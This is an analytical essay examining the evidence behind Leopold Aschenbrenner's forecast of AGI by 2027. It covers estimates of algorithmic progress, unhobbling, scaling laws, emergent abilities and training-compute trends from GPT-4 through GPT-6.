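Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute each weakened version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, the kind of network that the Transformer replaced, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Counting OOMs by adding the logarithms of separately measured gains assumes that the gains don't overlap, and here it would have overstated the total by 0.4 OOMs.

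Most of the remaining gain seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, the Transformer's advantage rose from about 8-fold at an easy loss target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating both curves to the compute of notable 2023 models gave an advantage of about 350-fold. The Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,400-fold. That is 2.1-fold a year, or 0.32 OOMs, from 2012 to 2023. The two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, account for 88% of the total in OOMs.

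Researchers already knew about both inventions when GPT-4 came out. A Transformer's advantage over an LSTM keeps growing as models get larger, but a developer who already uses Transformers gains nothing further from the switch. Gundlach and colleagues show how much this matters with "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year as compute grows, but relative to ordinary Transformers it stays constant at twofold. Aschenbrenner counts OOMs on top of GPT-4, but the rate he projects comes from comparisons with much older models. How much of that rate carries over depends on whether researchers keep finding new methods that improve on GPT-4's.

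Scale dependence would also link the two items he adds together. If growth in compute slows, growth in efficiency may slow with it, so errors in the two estimates would tend to add up instead of cancelling. Totals near 3 and near 6 OOMs would then be more likely than if the two were independent.

The main weakness of this work is the small scale of its experiments. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 figure is for 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on the curves staying straight for another five OOMs. Epoch AI considers this a heroic extrapolation. Estimates of the gain from the Transformer also vary widely. Ho and colleagues put it at 7.2-fold, while Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives 10- to 50-fold at large scale, well short of 350-fold.

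Better data may also explain much of the measured progress. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether gains came from methods that learn more from the same text or from better text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better text has mattered more, although he thinks advances in the algorithms themselves had begun to contribute more by 2025. In September 2026 Patel and Han published a small-scale test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, comparing the change in model design from GPT-2 to the later OLMo-2 with the change in training text over roughly the same years. GPT-2's text came mostly from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, about 9 billion tokens in an open reconstruction. Newer collections draw on the whole internet and use trained classifiers to pick out the most useful text for training. Patel and Han call it naive to conclude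 from their results that most AI progress from 2019 to 2024 was just better data engineering.

The tally treats savings from data and from algorithms the same way. But some of the largest savings come from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to reach a level that another model has already reached, but it does not by itself show how to build a model better than the best one available.

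This is the difference between catch-up and frontier progress, and it explains why one recent estimate is so high. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) measures how quickly the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls once some model has reached that score. The median fall across score levels was 16-fold a year, and the author expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter objected that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks or to have seen the questions in training, and the author accepted these as important limitations. In any case, Aschenbrenner's tally needs frontier progress, because he wants to know how good the best model of 2027 will be, not how little compute it would take to match GPT-4.

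Part of the difficulty is finding a lasting measure of performance, since models quickly reach the top of any one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks. It gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. The researchers fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models and estimated efficiency gains that were higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. They acknowledge that no single number can fully capture what a model can do.

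Agreement between estimates can be misleading. A February 2026 forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three well-known figures of about 3- or 4-fold a year and points out that two measure the compute needed for training, while the third measures the cost of running a model. Aschenbrenner's argument from prices also moves from one to the other, as he acknowledges.

| Estimate | What it measures | OOMs per year | Over four years |
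|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Pretraining efficiency | 0.5 | 2 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers | 0.40 (0.14 to 0.90) | 1.6 |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting text | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.80) | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text, against an LSTM | 0.32 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) | 4 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models | 1.3 (0.3 to 2.3) | 5.2 |

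The intervals are 95% for the two earlier studies and 80% for Epoch AI and MIRI. Epoch AI's figure is one author's best guess, which he says might change from day to day. He found published estimates for pretraining alone ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Aschenbrenner's 0.5 OOMs a year is somewhat high compared with estimates of the same quantity, but an efficiency gain of 1.3 to 1.7 OOMs by 2027 instead of 2 would hardly change his total. More seriously, most of the historical gain may have come from adopting the Transformer and then scaling it up, in which case nobody knows what rate to project from GPT-4.

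### Unhobbling has no agreed unit

The remaining item is unhobbling, which Aschenbrenner thinks is at least roughly as large as the others. Much of his evidence expresses gains as equivalent increases in compute. People rated a small model trained on human feedback as highly as one more than 100 times larger without such training. On mathematics, working through a problem step by step can be worth more than a tenfold increase in compute. A survey by Epoch AI found that techniques such as tools and scaffolding (organising a task into stages of planning, proposing and checking) were typically worth a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute on many benchmarks. On a set of tasks from METR, which evaluates AI models, better post-training, tools and scaffolding raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% for the raw model to nearly 40%.

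A technique's compute equivalent is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without it. This factor depends on the test. Working step by step helps a lot with a long calculation but should help much less with recalling a date, so it has no single value to add to a total. The figure for human feedback is based on what raters preferred, which is not the same as what a model can do. Some improvements, such as giving a model a web browser, have no compute equivalent because no amount of extra training on text can provide them.

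The compute equivalents of human feedback (2 OOMs), step-by-step working (1), and tools and scaffolding (0.7 to 1.5) add up to 3.7 to 4.5 OOMs, which would nearly double the tally from GPT-2 to GPT-4. This sum probably overstates the combined gain because the techniques overlap. Scaffolding often works by making a model reason in steps, and training on human feedback can teach it to do so unprompted. Gundlach and colleagues found that overlap cut the combined gain to about a third of what was predicted, even among changes to a single small model, where they could measure everything.

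Some gains would also be counted under both efficiency and unhobbling. In his most striking example of efficiency, Aschenbrenner says the price of getting about half the questions right on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell nearly 1,000-fold in under two years. (His notes give a 20-fold fall and then a 30-fold one, which make 600.) The cheaper models in that comparison had been through post-training, which he lists under unhobbling, citing the improvement in GPT-4's own MATH score from about 50% to 72%. He also lists longer context, which lets a model take in more text at once, under unhobbling, while describing it as effectively a large gain in compute efficiency.

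Whether a forecaster double-counts therefore depends on which efficiency rate they start from. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction and explicitly excluded post-training, so a forecaster could in principle add unhobbling to their 0.43 OOMs a year. Adding it to Epoch AI's tenfold a year would double-count, because that rate already includes post-training. The same is true of the "software" progress in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which covers fine-tuning, scaffolding and techniques for using more compute at inference. Reinforcement learning complicates this further, because the FLOP it uses count towards training compute while the better reasoning it produces counts as unhobbling.

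Aschenbrenner avoids most of these problems by keeping unhobbling out of his totals. But he relies on unhobbling to turn a chatbot into an agent that can work alone for weeks, so he gives no number for one of the most important steps in his forecast.

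## From a tally of compute to "AGI by 2027"

Aschenbrenner never sets out in steps how he gets from the tally to a machine that does a researcher's job, but his argument has five premises:

1. Effective compute will keep growing at about its recent rate until the end of 2027.
2. An equal number of OOMs brings an equal jump in ability.
3. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 ran from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.
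4. Another jump of that size reaches an AI researcher or engineer.
5. Unhobbling turns the resulting model from a chatbot into an agent that can do the job on its own.

He writes that the conclusion only requires "believing in straight lines on a graph", but only the premise about growth in compute concerns such a line. His explicit claim about ability is that models get better "predictably, reliably" with each OOM. The conclusion needs a stronger claim, because a model can get better with every OOM and still gain less each time.

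### The case for trusting the line

Aschenbrenner combines the original scaling laws with later estimates of compute and efficiency, and finds a consistent trend over more than 15 OOMs of effective compute. People who predicted that deep learning would fail at a particular task have often been proved wrong within a year or two. In January 2023, soon after GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A.

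His best example is MATH, a set of competition problems. When researchers released it in 2021, GPT-3 solved about 5% of the problems, and a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics solved about 40%. The benchmark's creators wrote that making models bigger would be impractical and that progress would probably need new algorithms. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted the best score for June 2022, and the median machine-learning researcher was more pessimistic. The actual score was about 50%, above the top of the forecasters' range. By the time of the essays, the best score was over 90%.

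This is a success for people who expected fast progress, but less clearly one for counting OOMs. The 50% came from Minerva, a Google model that answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer. In Aschenbrenner's terms, this method is closer to unhobbling than to scale. The benchmark's creators were therefore arguably partly right that scale alone would not be enough, while the forecasters expected it to take much longer for somebody to find what else was needed.

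### If the text runs out

The tally can continue only if larger models have enough text to learn from. Aschenbrenner notes that Meta's Llama 3 trained on over 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of much of the web, holds more than 100 trillion, but removing duplicates leaves about 30 trillion. Under the Chinchilla rule, text should grow by half as many OOMs as compute. A run with 100 times Llama 3's compute would therefore need 150 trillion tokens, or five passes through the deduplicated archive, and a run with 1,000 times the compute would need about 16 passes. Academic work he cites found that the benefit of repeating text fades to almost nothing after 16 passes. If Llama 3 stands in for GPT-4, his 2 OOMs of physical compute would fit within the available text and his 3 OOMs would use it up. This calculation doesn't account for spam in the archive.

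He says that without something new, progress would plateau. He expects developers to find it, for two reasons. First, people in the industry were confident, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who guessed that data would not be a blocker. Second, models learn from text very inefficiently. A student reads a few pages of a dense textbook, discusses them, tries the problems, fails and tries again, whereas a model in training skims the book once. He hopes that training on model-written text and reinforcement learning can supply the missing practice, much as AlphaGo first imitated human Go games and then played millions against itself.

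The insiders' confidence is weak evidence, because their results were secret and they had money at stake. The analogy with Go is also imperfect, because a program can tell who won a game of Go, but most work has no such clear result. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in *AI scaling myths* in June 2024, three weeks after the essays. They expected self-play to help in some areas, such as writing code, but not in most. They also argued that a trend line doesn't show when the trend will end. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then stopped in the 2000s when manufacturers decided that going further wasn't worth the cost.

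By that December the industry had become less confident in scaling. News reports described problems with the next generation of models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder to whom Aschenbrenner dedicated the essays, said the 2010s had been the age of scaling. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), nevertheless thought it premature to declare scaling dead, since nobody outside the companies knew whether the larger models had failed or merely been delayed. They objected to how much weight people gave to insiders, whose forecasts had reversed so quickly.

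Aschenbrenner concludes that the shortage of data widens the error bars in both directions. Developers might stall, or they might find a way for models to learn from less text that brings more progress than the old trend would have. This seems right, and it means a steady line is not the most natural forecast.

### What five OOMs do to the error on text

Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, which can be used to check whether equal OOMs bring equal jumps. Five OOMs, a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute, multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05 × 5) = 10^−0.25, or 0.56, which is a 44% reduction. Ho and colleagues later got almost the same exponent from a different set of models. Kaplan and colleagues expected a smaller exponent, 0.03, once the supply of text limits a model, and five OOMs would then reduce the loss by only 29%.

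The table starts from a loss of 2, a little below what their formula gives for GPT-2's compute. It also converts each loss L into e^−L, the typical probability (geometric mean) that the model gives to the actual next token.

| Effective compute | Loss (exponent 0.05) | Typical probability | Loss (exponent 0.03) | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.00 | 14% | 2.00 | 14% |
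| 5 OOMs more | 1.12 | 32% | 1.42 | 24% |
| 10 OOMs more | 0.63 | 53% | 1.00 | 37% |

Whether the two steps are equal depends on the scale. With the exponent of 0.05, the loss falls by 0.88 in the first step and 0.49 in the second, while the typical probability rises by 19 percentage points and then 21.

In *Three Observations* (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each OOM adds the same amount. Kaplan's law makes this true if intelligence is defined as minus the logarithm of the loss. Each OOM then adds 0.05 units, and any five add 0.25. But nobody knows how many of these units separate a high-school student from a researcher. Altman's resources also include data and the compute for running the model, so his OOMs differ from Aschenbrenner's. Altman adds that the economic value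 of each further unit grows super-exponentially, which would explain why companies keep paying for such poor returns on compute, but he gives no data for it.

The figures in the table are too optimistic at the low end, because language is partly unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore gives the law with a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α

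Here L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A is a constant. Kaplan and colleagues guessed, with great uncertainty, that L∞ might be near 1.7 for their kind of text. Their formula without L∞ gives a loss of about 1.4 to 1.5 for GPT-4's compute, which is already below that guess.

Small reductions in loss matter more when loss has a floor. If the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss falls from 2.00 to 1.85, the total has dropped by less than 8% but the avoidable part has halved. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a small move towards the floor might bring a significant gain in quality. That gain is hard to measure because, as *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, nobody can work out from text alone how much of the loss is avoidable. The slow fall in loss is therefore poor evidence that abilities will improve either slowly or at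 a steady rate.

There is also little theory for predicting how far the trend will continue. A commentary in Fortune (2025) compares the scaling laws to Moore's law, an observation that held for decades and then arguably weakened. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model. Their theory predicts them from statistics of the text, but only when data is the limiting factor, and they tested it on two fairly small collections. Ho and colleagues found that the best-known fitted laws have similar slopes up to about 10^22 FLOP and diverge strongly beyond it. GPT-4's training compute is already about three OOMs past that point.

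### Whether skills improve smoothly

Loss is an average over all text, so it doesn't separately measure the particular skills that a forecast of AGI is about. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called abilities emergent if small models lack them and larger ones have them, and concluded that nobody can predict them simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If the abilities that matter for research are emergent, five more OOMs might bring major new abilities, but nobody could say which ones or when.

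In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed the apparent emergence of abilities to the way answers are scored. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability p^5.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number wrong |
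|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.05 |

The last column falls steadily as p rises, but the middle column stays near zero and then shoots up. A test with only 20 questions would probably show the 3% as zero. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real tokens are not independent, but they found the same pattern when they had models of the GPT-3 family add and multiply. With all-or-nothing scoring, ability on longer answers seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, improvement was steady, and with more test questions even the smallest models did better than chance.

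They then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model's top choice is right. For LaMDA, a Google model, they replaced the multiple-choice rule with one that takes account of the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the jumps disappeared. They also created apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring them harshly.

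Aschenbrenner cites this work to support his claim that skills follow smooth trends on the right graph. An article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went further, giving one implication as the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The experiments don't show that, because Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth measures for tasks whose results already existed, while a forecaster needs the right measure in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a smooth measure would make new abilities predictable, but doubt that anyone can easily find one for tasks that combine several skills.

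The harsh scoring rule is also often the one that matters. An employer wants to know whether the program works, and a program that is 95% correct may not run. If a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a worker needs to get each step right 99.3% of the time to finish half of such jobs. For 1,000 steps the figure is 99.93%. Each tenfold increase in the length of the job requires a tenfold cut in the error rate. If errors at work fell as slowly as the loss on text, that cut would take 20 OOMs. Scores on MATH rose far faster than that would suggest, so some skills clearly improve much more quickly than loss. But then a forecaster needs a separate curve for each skill and a pass mark for each curve. (People also notice their mistakes and fix them, which the calculation ignores, and how well a model does this is yet another unknown.)

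### The school-age scale

Aschenbrenner replaces all these curves with a single scale of human ages. He places GPT-3 at the level of an elementary-school pupil, between a preschooler and a high-school student. He concedes that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed" but finds it informative.

The scale has three points and no unit, and its labels come from what impressed people when each model appeared. GPT-2 impressed them with a passable paragraph about the Civil War, the best of ten attempts. No preschooler could have written it, but GPT-2 also struggled to count to five and, unlike a preschooler, could not learn a new game by playing it. A single label hides this unevenness, and someone who gave more weight to other skills could have chosen other ages.

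The scale can still be extended in numbers. If a preschooler is 4 and a high-school student 17, GPT-2 to GPT-4 covered 13 years of childhood in 4.5 to 6 OOMs, or 2.2 to 2.9 years per OOM. Five more OOMs would bring the model to age 28 to 31, and Aschenbrenner's full range of 3 to 6 OOMs gives about 24 to 34. This fits his expectation of models that outperform people with PhDs. But children get better at nearly everything between 4 and 17, whereas adults specialise between 17 and 30, and most 30-year-olds could not do an AI researcher's job. The step from high school to research therefore depends on which 30-year-old Aschenbrenner chooses to compare the model with.

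### From exams to a job

The evidence for calling GPT-4 a smart high-school student came largely from exams, including the SAT and Advanced Placement exams, on which it did better than the vast majority of students. But by itself it solved only about 2% of the real software-engineering tasks in SWE-bench, according to Aschenbrenner's figures in the same essay. An exam question takes minutes, has a known answer and contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a researcher has to decide what to ask and may not find out for weeks whether it was a good question.

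Narayanan and colleagues describe the difference as a gap between capability and reliability. A model may be able to do a task, but not dependably enough for people to stop checking. Their example is a food-delivery app that works 80% of the time. They say that making a system reliable often takes different methods from making it capable, and that the methods for reliability depend on the application.

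Aschenbrenner replies that GPT-4 already had most of the raw intelligence but was hobbled. He has some evidence, since putting GPT-4 inside Devin, an early software-engineering agent, raised its SWE-bench score to between 14% and 23%. But this defence can excuse any failure, because good results can be credited to a model's intelligence and bad ones to its hobbling. Only later improvement in the hobbled skill can settle the matter.

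He expects three changes to produce the drop-in remote worker, an agent that joins a company as a new employee would. The model would learn about the company from its documents and messages, think for much longer about each problem, and use a computer as a person does. He says the longer thinking will require a new kind of training, because the internet has very few records of someone's reasoning over a month of work, but he thinks a small amount of reinforcement learning might be enough.

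He also writes that this worker would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, "but possibly not even that much better". If so, building the agent doesn't require most of the five OOMs, and its arrival depends on when researchers find the right techniques. Eight months later, Altman imagined a more modest agent that could do most of what a software engineer with a few years' experience can do on tasks of up to a couple of days, but would need a lot of supervision and wouldn't have the biggest new ideas.

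### What the extrapolation supports

In June 2024 a reader could be confident that models with more effective compute would predict text better, and that scores on existing tests would keep rising as long as effective compute kept growing. It was also reasonable to expect, as Aschenbrenner did, that models would master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two. The best model then scored about 60%, against about 80% for PhDs in the relevant field. The evidence for claims about which jobs a model could do was much weaker, because those claims depend on the school-age scale and on unhobbling.

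He states his conclusion with varying strength. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and says the possibility deserves to be taken "extremely seriously", but he also writes that "we are on course for AGI by 2027" and, a few lines later, that the error bars are large. The argument works only if all five premises hold. If a reader gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or 33%. At 70% each it is 17%, and at 90% it is 59%.

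These figures only illustrate how doubts about the premises combine, since nobody has measured any of the five probabilities, and the premises about school ages are too vague to be exactly true or false. AGI could also arrive by a route the argument leaves out, such as the algorithmic breakthrough that Aschenbrenner says could bring it even earlier. Still, a chance of one in six or one in three is enough to call AGI by 2027 plausible and to justify preparing for it. To say that we are on course for it, a reader would need to be about 90% sure of every premise, and the evidence for the last three was far too weak for that.

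## Training compute since GPT-4, and how long its growth can last

Of the five premises behind AGI by 2027, only the growth of compute can be checked against published numbers while the forecast is still running. Aschenbrenner extends a trend of half an OOM a year in physical training compute from GPT-4, which makes his line

C(t) = 2.1 × 10^25 × 10^(0.5 × t)

The line starts at GPT-4's release in March 2023, at Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and rises by half an order of magnitude (OOM) per year. It passes 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in March 2025 and reaches about 5 × 10^27 at the end of 2027. A model's gap from the line, in OOMs, is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its training compute to the line's value on its release date. A model half an OOM below the line is a year behind schedule.

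### Published estimates against the line

| Model | Released | Estimated FLOP | Essays' line on that date | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 | +0.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), from test scores | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^26 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4.5, from hardware | February 2025 | about 2 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 0 |
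| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^26 | −0.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^26 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | no figure, probably below GPT-4.5 | 3.3 × 10^26 | probably −0.2 or lower |

GPT-4.5 has two rows because the two estimates of its compute differ by half an OOM. The lower one, from Epoch AI's list of mid-2025, seems to be based on benchmark scores. Epoch fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its scores. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A worse fault for testing Aschenbrenner's argument is that the method assumes the relationship between compute and scores that the test should establish. If a developer uses a lot of compute and gets a disappointing model, the method gives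 a low estimate of the compute.

The higher figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 30% of peak speed the total would be 9 × 10^25 to 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The middle of that range falls almost exactly on the line.

In the table, both models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are ahead of schedule. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Three times is about half an OOM, and the line rose by 1.25 OOMs over the same period. The models with the most training compute were often not the best ones, so the record for compute could climb while the compute used for the best models barely grew. Aschenbrenner's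 comparison with schoolchildren is about the best models, and for those the line was about 0.8 OOMs too high by September 2025.

His growth estimate for the largest runs was, if anything, cautious. Shortly before the essays came out, Epoch AI recommended a baseline of 4- to 5-fold growth a year for frontier models, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, growth of 0.5 OOMs a year adds up to 2.4 OOMs, while 0.7 OOMs a year adds up to 3.4.

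Public data on training compute becomes much sparser after the summer of 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The essays' line passed Grok 4's figure in December 2025 and was almost 0.4 OOMs above it by September 2026. This gap does not show that growth has slowed, because the closed laboratories rarely disclose their training compute and their 2026 models may have no public estimate at all. Epoch's summary may also be out of date, since a bigger data centre had already overtaken the one it listed as the largest.

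### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until 2025, OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number GPT version. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had intended a model known internally as Orion to be GPT-5. Orion never showed a large improvement across the board, and OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

The name GPT-4.5 fits because OpenAI was aiming for a tenfold increase in compute, or one OOM, which is half the usual step between whole-numbered versions. The web notes *GPT 4.5* quote an interview in which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, explained that no single cluster was big enough, so the engineers had to spread the run over several. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, its existing general-purpose model.

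GPT-4.5 scored at least as well as past scaling would predict, according to tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, though many people took the model as proof that scaling had stopped working. The post estimated the effect of compute from Meta's Llama 3 family, which includes eight text-only models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months, so their methods can't have differed much, and most of the difference in their scores should come from compute. The post then extended that relationship by one OOM from GPT-4 to predict GPT-4.5's scores. This assumes that GPT-4.5 really had ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and that OpenAI's models improve with scale as Meta's do. If both are true, the extra OOM had its usual effect but no longer impressed people, which is a problem for forecasts that translate OOMs into school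 years.

OpenAI also faced competition from a much smaller model. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI. He believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the nickname for an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch estimates that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5.

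GPT-5 was released in August 2025. If it had followed the old pattern, its pretraining would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. In September, Epoch AI argued that GPT-5's whole training run had very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which would make it the first model in the series to use less than its predecessor.

Epoch's explanation is a change in post-training. Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they learned to make reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch's rough estimate is that the new methods cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of ten. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match that performance with $20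 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments take longer and cost more on a large model, and good post-training data takes a while to design and collect. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a model soon, since Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since as early as November 2023. Epoch's account is an outsider's reconstruction, though it fits what the former employees told Fortune.

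The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 covers only their final training runs. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included.

OpenAI made a better model with less compute, which fits Aschenbrenner's view that developers could gain a great deal by fixing what hobbles their models. But one of the trends in his 2024 tally reversed at the leading company for a whole generation, so the improvement did not come from a rising count of OOMs.

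The saving in compute could not last, because it came from expanding post-training, which was very small to begin with. Tripling post-training raises total training compute by only 2% when post-training is 1% of the total, but doubles it when post-training is half. Epoch therefore expected post-training to stop growing so fast within about a year, and thought OpenAI would probably use more compute to train GPT-6 than it had used for GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but nobody outside the company can check that forecast without a compute figure.

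### Whether a larger run is still possible by the end of 2027

Aschenbrenner thought physical compute was very likely to grow 2 orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4's, which would take about four times Grok 4's compute. He thought 3 orders of magnitude was plausible, which would take about forty times Grok 4's compute.

The hardware for a training run 2 OOMs larger than GPT-4's already exists. According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, the largest data centre in December 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-sized runs a month, so a run 100 times that size would have occupied the whole site for up to five months. Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month by the end of 2027, which would cut the time to about two weeks. A run 1,000 times the size of GPT-4's would still take more than four months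 there. To finish by the end of 2027, it would have to start while the site was smaller, so reaching 3 OOMs by then looks difficult unless a developer combines several sites.

These figures show what a developer could do with an entire data centre, but developers also use their chips for other work. Training runs have grown more slowly than the capacity to do them, but Epoch thinks they could catch up quickly.

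### "This decade or bust"

Aschenbrenner's essays also contain an argument about timing that doesn't depend on 2027. He used to think it was a fallacy to single out this decade as the likely one for AGI, since if nobody knows what AGI takes, the probability should be spread over many decades. He now thinks the uncertainty should be spread over OOMs of effective compute instead of years. If each OOM has a similar chance of being enough for AGI, then AGI is far more likely to arrive in a year when developers add a whole OOM than in a year when they add a tenth of one.

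He expects developers to add more than ten OOMs over this decade and to go several times more slowly after the early 2030s, because three sources of growth are close to being used up:

- Spending on a single model has gone from a million dollars, once an outrageous sum, towards clusters costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion. Beyond that it can only grow with the economy. At 2% a year, a tenfold increase takes 116 years.
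- Chips have improved faster than Moore's law because designers specialised them for AI, moving from general-purpose processors to GPUs and from 64-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. They can only do this once.
- Algorithmic progress has benefited from fast-growing budgets and a growing share of the world's technical talent. He expects it to slow when most of the suitable people already work on AI, but calls this the hardest of the three to predict.

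Recent data support the claim about spending. Epoch's *Trends in AI* puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 OOMs, and the growth in chip performance per dollar at 1.49-fold, or 0.17 OOMs. These add up to 0.71 OOMs a year, matching the observed growth in training compute. So about three-quarters of that growth comes from companies spending more money, and money must run out first.

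The argument's strength depends on how widely a forecaster spreads probability across OOMs. Suppose someone in 2023 gave each of the next 20 OOMs above GPT-4 a 5% chance of being the one that is enough. If compute grows by one OOM a year until the end of 2030 and by 0.2 OOMs a year afterwards, the yearly chance is 5% through 2030 and 1% after that.

| Period | OOMs added | Chance, seen from 2023 | Chance, if no AGI by the end of 2026 |
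|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to end of 2026 | 3.8 | 19% | – |
| 2027 to 2030 | 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 2 | 10% | 12% |
| After 2040 | 10.2 | 51% | 63% |

This supports what Aschenbrenner says about the most likely year, since each year before 2031 is five times as likely as any year after it. But it also makes the "bust" more likely than not. He accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the median date. For the median to fall in this decade, the probability would have to be spread much more narrowly and concentrated on the next few OOMs, and his comparison of models with schoolchildren would have to justify that.

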